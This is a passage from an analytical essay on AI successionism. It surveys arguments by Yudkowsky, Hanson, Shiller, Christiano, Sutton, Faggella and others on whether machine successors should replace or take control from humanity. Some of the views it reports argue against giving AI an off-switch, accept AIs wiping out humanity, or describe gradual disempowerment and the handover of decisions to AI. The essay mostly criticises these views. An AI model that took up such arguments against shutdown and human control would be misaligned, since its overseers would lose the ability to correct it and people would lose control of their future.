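Yudkowsky argued that even a superintelligence would not notice the mistake, because it would judge its options by the goals it already had, and by those goals it would be making none. He also did not think every intelligent being must develop boredom. A machine that maximizes one thing has a reason to try alternatives for a while, and then to repeat the best one it can find.

Yudkowsky's argument breaks the link between Moravec's first two premises. Moravec expected machines to carry on what matters in us because people build and teach them. But a machine could learn everything humans know without wanting anything humans want, just as a con artist can know what his victim loves without loving it himself. If Yudkowsky is right, people have to deliberately design machines to share human values.

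Yudkowsky also answered readers who, like Moravec, were tired of the "same old human soap opera". He was happy with a galaxy full of beings whose lives he could never understand, but he argued that the wish for a strange and wonderful universe is itself a human value. A machine without that value would have no reason to create such a universe, and might fill space with paperclips, his usual example of a pointless goal.

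The essay is more a statement of this position than a proof. Yudkowsky said the full argument would take him back through three-quarters of his earlier posts. In the comments, preserved under the heading *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the economist Robin Hanson said he had read them all and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been "terribly lucky" to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path only looks lucky because we judge it by the values it gave us. That explains why it looks lucky but leaves open how many other kinds of mind we would be glad to have as heirs. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that an evolved alien species was highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to get bored as we do, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. He thought a badly designed AI was less likely to have pleasure or boredom.

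Another commenter thought the future would be dull only if one mind won outright and pursued one goal relentlessly, whereas many competing minds would produce variety. Bostrom's outsourcers are a reason not to rely on this, because competition might also remove consciousness. But the comment also points to a danger in Bostrom's remedy, since a singleton with slightly wrong values is what Yudkowsky feared.

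Good successors could still be likely even if few possible minds have good values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. The case for alignment is that developers can likewise aim for good values, though this leaves open which values to choose. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, since some humans are sadists.

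### Hanson on law

Hanson, on whose blog Yudkowsky had published the essay, thought it was a mistake to rely on shared values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared planning for the age of robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson argued that humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans. Even a modest income, he thought, should buy a comfortable place in such a rich universe. Humans would then live on what they own, rather than on taxes they have to keep voting for, as in Moravec's proposal.

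In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson traced the fear of robots to an ancient fear of strangers. Our ancestors could keep peace only with people like themselves, but humans have since developed trade, contracts and treaties, which work between people who want very different things. Each side only needs to know what behaviour to expect from the other and be able to translate what it says.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines why robots far stronger than humans might obey the law. Robots gain by robbing a human if the property, minus the cost of taking it, is worth more than anything the human would produce with it. If a farm is worth 100 to a robot, the farmer would produce 5, and theft costs 20, the robot gains by stealing the farm. But if robots rely on the same courts for their own safety, a theft that weakens the courts might cost them 200, more than the farm is worth. The blogger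 who wrote the piece had doubted Hanson, thinking law would protect us only while AI was about as weak as we are, but now partly agreed with him.

This defence protects against theft but not against a change in the law. Bostrom had warned that powerful minds might influence governments to pass laws in their favour. The robots could then take the farm legally and still keep their courts. Hanson himself listed being outbid by the rich, which is how humans die out in Moravec's free market, among the fears that remain even when peace holds. People who owned land or shares in robot companies would be fairly safe, since their property would rise in value with everything else, but people who had only their wages would not.

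*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects to Hanson that trading with the world economy is good, but it would be far better if the economy's "most heartfelt wish" were to please you. Someone who could choose would therefore want more than peace, which is a reason to try for alignment. Hanson's argument is more useful as a guide to what might protect people if alignment fails. Others have tried to combine alignment with Hanson's approach. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) proposes a "law-first" approach to alignment, which recalls Moravec's plan to build corporate law into a company's mind.

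In his 2023 posts on fear of AI, Hanson argued that the values of human descendants would also drift from ours, so anyone who objects to robots merely for wanting different things should object to distant grandchildren too. Yudkowsky could reply that he never minded difference, provided that what makes life worth living survives. But Bostrom's upload scenario shows how even descendants of humans can lose that. Hanson is right that keeping the future biological would not ensure that it is good. Still, it hardly follows that a machine with arbitrary goals is as safe as a grandchild, who at least starts with a human brain.

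### Shiller on better lives

Moravec wanted the machines to continue us. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gave an argument that doesn't depend on this, because it rests on how well the successors' own lives would go:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important feature of ours, including consciousness, and leave out such defects as ageing and cruelty.
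2. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if this changes who those future beings are.
3. Artificial creatures could live far better lives than humans, and do so on fewer resources.
4. So once we can make them, we should engineer our own extinction and give them the resources.

Shiller put most of his effort into the second step. Most people think it wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain, even though our choices also affect who will be born, so the people who suffer might otherwise never have existed. The wrong must then lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, rather than in making those particular people worse off. Shiller argued that if we have reason not to choose the worse future, we have similar reason to choose the better one.

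Shiller ruled out force and suicide. People would have fewer children or none, the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company, and nobody would lose the right to reproduce. He called replacement the "good and decent" course and left open whether it was an obligation. In a footnote he found it about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, to end the suffering of wild animals and free more resources. Many readers will take this as evidence against the second step. He accepted that sceptics could read his whole argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

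Shiller argued that starting from scratch would probably be easier than improving humans, and that even perfected humans would need farmland. He added that if imperfection makes life richer, designers could include the right amount of it. He compared our attachment to our own species to bias in favour of our own sex or race. But people can want humanity to continue without thinking that other beings matter less. They have plans and loyalties that depend on future humans, and ending the species would frustrate them. It is hard to call that a minor loss without first deciding that those attachments count for little.

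Shiller's first assumption also presupposes what Yudkowsky thought so difficult. Anyone able to build minds to that specification is well on the way to building machines that protect humans, so Shiller can't rely on Moravec's claim that humanity is doomed anyway.

### When to hand over control

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

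Christiano began by distinguishing whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether we should want it to act on its preferences. Moravec's talk of children treats these as one question. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* also stresses that an AI may deserve moral concern even if we should not want it to act on its preferences. We should not mistreat a conscious AI, but we need not be happy with whatever it does with the universe. Christiano thought comparing AIs to corporations was just as accurate as comparing them to children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit. He also warned that companies would soon be able to make AI systems that are very good at seeming sympathetic, whether or not they deserve sympathy.

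Still, Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his example, people simulate an Earth on which evolution produces a civilisation. The builders hand over control to this civilisation only if a test shows that its members would do the same for a decent alien civilisation rather than risk extinction. If every civilisation followed this rule, each would give up its own world and receive another, and all would avoid that risk. If only one in ten passed, the builders would need about ten simulations to find a suitable heir. Christiano called the scheme "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical, but he used it to show that a good successor need not obey its makers.

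One reader objected that such a civilisation would be good only because its values resembled ours, so it would be aligned after all. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "aligned", which Christiano used narrowly for an AI that tries to do what its operators want. But the objection brings Christiano closer to Yudkowsky, since Christiano's best candidates are beings that evolved much as we did.

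Christiano advised building aligned AI if possible, because it lets people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible. He called a good but unaligned successor a "plausible Plan B". When pressed for a number, he guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, though he could imagine revising this to zero or to above 90%.

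### As well as humans, or in place of them

These arguments let someone want good successors without wanting humans to disappear. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This doesn't require our extinction. Hanson's retirees live alongside the robots, and Christiano was asking mainly about the rest of the universe, not about what happens to people on Earth. An essay in Forethought's newsletter suggests a bargain in which current values govern the nearby region of space, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

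Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle the choice either, because a civilisation of machines with all our values could satisfy it after the last human had died. People who also want humans to survive and control their own future want human-preserving alignment.

Shiller argued for replacement because humans use resources that better-off beings could use. Yet in answer to the worry that extinction would reduce diversity, he allowed that we might keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. His dispute with people who want humanity to survive is therefore partly about how many humans there should be, which depends on how scarce resources are. On a crowded Earth, every farm takes up land that those beings could use, but if they had the rest of the solar system, leaving Earth to humans would deprive them of very little, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on this planet.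 Moravec instead expected replacement because he did not think anyone could keep the wild machines away from Earth. If he was right, humans could lose Earth even if the machines had little need for it.

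## Successionism as a public dispute (2023 to December 2026)

For two decades after Joy's essay, people argued about machine successors mostly in books, journals and specialist blogs. Richard Sutton took the argument to a much larger audience. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and has since won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In "AI Succession", a talk for a Shanghai conference in July 2023, he urged people to "embrace and prepare for" succession instead of resisting it. Like Moravec, he was not alarmed by the possibility that machines could "displace us from existence", a warning he repeated from Moravec.

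He was blunter in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Biological extinction was "not the point", he said, because humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, replied that people who think this way are "playing dice with humanity's future" and that doing so should be a crime.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton gave his reasoning in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the interview as *Richard Sutton*:

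1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. The first step of his argument plays the same role as Moravec's claim that competition makes these technologies unstoppable, and it has the same weakness, since governments banned chemical weapons without sharing a view of how to run the world. The fourth step generalizes Moravec's story of the marsupials, and it is plausible if the machines pursue their own goals or if their owners leave them free to compete.

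None of this makes succession good, and Sutton himself said that the outcomes could be good or bad. He has separate reasons for optimism. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also asks people to take the point of view of the universe, which in his account has gone from dust to stars to planets and life, and is now moving from life that copies itself to designed beings. Moravec had described a similar change, from genes to culture. But the universe has no point of view, and an enormous change can still be bad.

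Sutton does not use Moravec's argument that a comet or some other catastrophe will destroy biological humanity anyway. Moravec also asserted that the machines are our children, whereas Sutton told Patel that whether to see them as offspring or as strangers "feels to me like a choice". That weakens the argument, because if people are free to see the machines either way, kinship can't be a reason to welcome them.

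Patel accepted all four steps and still objected. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were kin. Sutton answered that most people already have no say over who controls the atom bombs, and called the present state of the world "pretty bad". But having little power is a poor reason to accept losing the rest. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind of change he was being offered.

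Patel then suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat children, by teaching it honesty and a refusal to do harm but not planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, then proposed one himself, that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This concession fits badly with his first step, because if nobody is in charge of the world, it is hard to see who would make sure that succession stays voluntary.

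Sutton has also used the comparison with children to argue against control. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents would not want one, but they do expect police and courts to restrain their child once he or she is an adult. Moravec had wanted such restraints on the robot companies he imagined, too. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" when asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity.

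### Heirs trained on human writing

Moravec expected household robots to come first and general intelligence to grow out of them by 2040. Instead, companies trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and these models became capable of office work while robots still struggled with housework. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's.

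This helps Moravec's case in one way. He said that machines would inherit our culture, and today's language models learn from it more directly than any robot he described. But Sutton considers these models a dead end. He told Patel that they only mimic people, and that systems that learn from their own experience will replace them. The successors he expects would owe less to human culture than today's models do. That should worry anyone who hopes machine successors will resemble us because they were trained on our books.

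### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, has tried to specify which successors would deserve to take over. He calls his programme "Worthy Successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1993. According to a Wired report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. In 2025 he invited AI researchers and philosophers to a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, and that September he held another symposium in New York. Sigal Samuel described the New York event in Vox in May 2026.

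Faggella requires a successor to be conscious and able to keep developing and creating new kinds of value. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, as Moravec's exchange with Searle's defenders showed. Competition could easily produce the second trait without consciousness, as happens to Bostrom's uploads when they hand over their mental work module by module. Faggella's standard is therefore much more demanding than Moravec's, and most of the machines that companies might build would be unworthy under it. He draws this conclusion himself, and told Wired that, if anything, his group wanted to slow AI down.

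Faggella's definition answers the complaint that successionists would accept any machine, but it leaves open who "you" refers to. A machine that he would gladly put in charge might horrify other people.

### From "speciesist" to "bootloader"

Elon Musk used to describe himself as humanity's defender in this dispute. By his account, he told Google's cofounder Larry Page that AI must not endanger humans, and Page called him a "speciesist". The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, tells much the same story in *Life 3.0* (2017). *The Silicon Man*, a 2026 essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, opens with an August 2014 tweet in which Musk hoped that humans are not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer by loading its operating system, after which it has nothing left to do.

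On October 5, 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collected the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk was claiming that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted the post more mildly, as recasting Musk's old warning while he remained concerned about safety.

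The setting slightly supports the milder reading of Musk's bootloader post. President Trump had just ordered that artificial intelligence be renamed "Super Intelligence", and Musk was enthusiastically adopting the term, as Pearl (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*. Musk was replying to a fan who had noted that he was already using the term in 2014, so he may have been playing on his own old tweet. He also did not write that humans should die out. Still, he had once hoped that humanity would be more than a bootloader, and now he was describing how a bootloader could succeed. That is a real change of tone, though one post is weak evidence of a settled philosophy.

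### Preferring one's own kind

Page's insult is a fair criticism only if it is wrong to favour humans for being human. The writer Arjun Panickssery has defended preferring one's own kind, and his defence doesn't require humans to be better than other minds. A mother feeds her own child first because of her relationship with that child, not because she thinks the neighbour's child matters less to the world.

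Successionists can reply that racists also defend favoring their own kind. They would be right to warn that partiality can be used to excuse wrongs. Partiality may justify saving your own child from a fire before a stranger's, but not robbing the stranger. Likewise, people who prefer humanity would have no right to torture conscious machines. Declining to build machines that will take humanity's place is much easier to defend, because it wrongs nobody who exists.

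Moravec would also have trouble calling such loyalty a prejudice, because his own argument relies on it. He asked people to be glad for the machines because they are people's own offspring. If parental feeling is a good reason to welcome mind children, it must also be a good reason to care about human children.

### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asked why people would come to believe successionism whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. A story in which humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable removes this conflict and lets them see themselves as heroes. Kulveit expected such stories to draw on older material, and one of his examples is Moravec's passage about mind children.

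A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write nearly the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit granted that he had overlapping concerns about the culture of AI doom and that more than one example would have been better. The objection is partly sound, since a comforting belief may be true. Moravec also fits the theory poorly, because he reached his view in the 1980s, long before anybody was racing to build superintelligence. Kulveit's account may explain why the idea appealed to AI developers in the 2020s, but it explains the idea's origin less well.

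Kulveit makes a better argument in the appendix to his essay. He thinks successionists defend a modest claim, that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, and then act as though they had defended a much bolder one, that the succession we are likely to get is good. Sutton's interview is open to this criticism. The succession he calls inevitable comes from competition that nobody controls, while the succession he calls desirable is voluntary. An argument for voluntary succession doesn't show that succession through uncontrolled competition would be good.

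### Replacing humans with altered humans

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, dislikes the word "successionism" for a different reason. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argued that the word draws attention to people who want new machines to displace us and away from a larger group who want transformed humans to displace us. Torres's examples include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that uploads might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

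Moravec belongs to both groups. He wanted to be uploaded, and his Exes include former people as well as former companies. He would have seen little point in distinguishing them, because he counted machines built from scratch as descendants too. Sutton's phrase "digital intelligence or augmented humans" also covers both. Torres is therefore right that someone can oppose replacement by AI and still expect biological humans to disappear.

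Torres goes further and argues that it makes little difference if people say they want ordinary humans and posthumans to live side by side, because the posthumans would find us useless and in the way, and we would soon die out. Moravec made the same forecast about his space-dwelling machines. But predicting that someone's plans would lead to extinction is not evidence that they want it, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly say our species should die out. Calling Amodei a "pro-extinctionist" blurs the difference between wanting human extinction and underestimating the risk of it.

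### Nobody asked the rest of us

One objection to all these plans is that most of humanity has not agreed to them. Kulveit framed this as a matter of basic legitimacy, arguing that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants machines to inherit it will have to use force or trickery.

Successionists have several answers. Sutton says that change should be voluntary, and Shiller proposed that people simply have fewer children. The objection would disappear if everyone really agreed, but a majority vote would not be enough, since a majority can raise its neighbours' taxes but has no right to end their lives. Another answer is that succession is inevitable, so nobody's consent matters, but then it doesn't matter whether anybody welcomes it either. Moravec might have said, correctly, that parents don't consent to being outlived, but children do not normally cause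 their parents' deaths by taking over the land that feeds them.

Consent can also fail without anyone using force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. If machines do these jobs more cheaply, companies and officials who keep humans involved will lose to those who don't. Each step may look like an ordinary business decision, but together the steps could permanently take control away from people without anyone having voted for it. For example, a state that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and Moravec's plan for humanity's retirement depends on such a state.

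### Survival without control

Officially, the leading laboratories do not want machines to replace humanity. Altman and his OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman said in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Anthropic, like most AI companies, says it aims to align its models with human values. But the companies are competing to build more capable systems, and Kulveit and colleagues would expect that competition to weaken these stated intentions.

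Individual employees can sound different. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a man at a large AI lab who told her that he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrives. Teslo calls the more willing version of this view "handoverism", in which humans survive and an AI they trust directs their future. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a form of it, provided people first make sure that the AI is fully aligned.

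Teslo thinks successionism is uncommon and distinguishes it from handoverism, in which humans survive. Yet handoverism gives up half of what human-preserving alignment is meant to protect. Moravec's tame machines were supposed to keep people comfortable and take orders from voters, and a handover keeps only the comfort. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) warned in December that the world is nearing a point where key decisions could pass from people to machines, a concern that human survival alone does little to address.

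### What the surveys measure

There seems to be no sound survey of how many researchers or citizens are successionists. The best-known survey of AI researchers had 2,778 participants in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. These estimates don't show whether the respondents would mind such an outcome.

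Online commenters sometimes say that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept AI replacing humanity, but they don't cite a survey. The journalist Jasmine Sun has attended parties and conducted off-the-record interviews in Silicon Valley's AI circles. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, she found a small group with "successionist-lite" views, who are indifferent to AIs running things or would even prefer it. Her reporting is good evidence that such people exist, but it can't show how common they are.

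In *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Teslo reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults. Of those polled, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. A world without work was rejected by 65% and welcomed by only 20%, although Moravec had expected people to take easily to a comfortable retirement.

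*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accused an earlier Blue Rose poll of leading with alarming results and burying a nearly even split between optimists and pessimists. But Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* also found that Americans prefer humans to make consequential decisions.

In contrast, The Heartland Institute's *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025) found that 41% of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported a theoretical proposal to let advanced AI control most public policy decisions. The difference may come from the respondents' age, the question's wording, or many people's dislike of their politicians. Wanting an AI to set policy also does not imply wanting it to outlive humanity. A useful survey would have to ask separately whether people would accept AI in charge, whether they would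 accept human extinction if conscious machines lived on, and whether their answer would change if the machines felt nothing.
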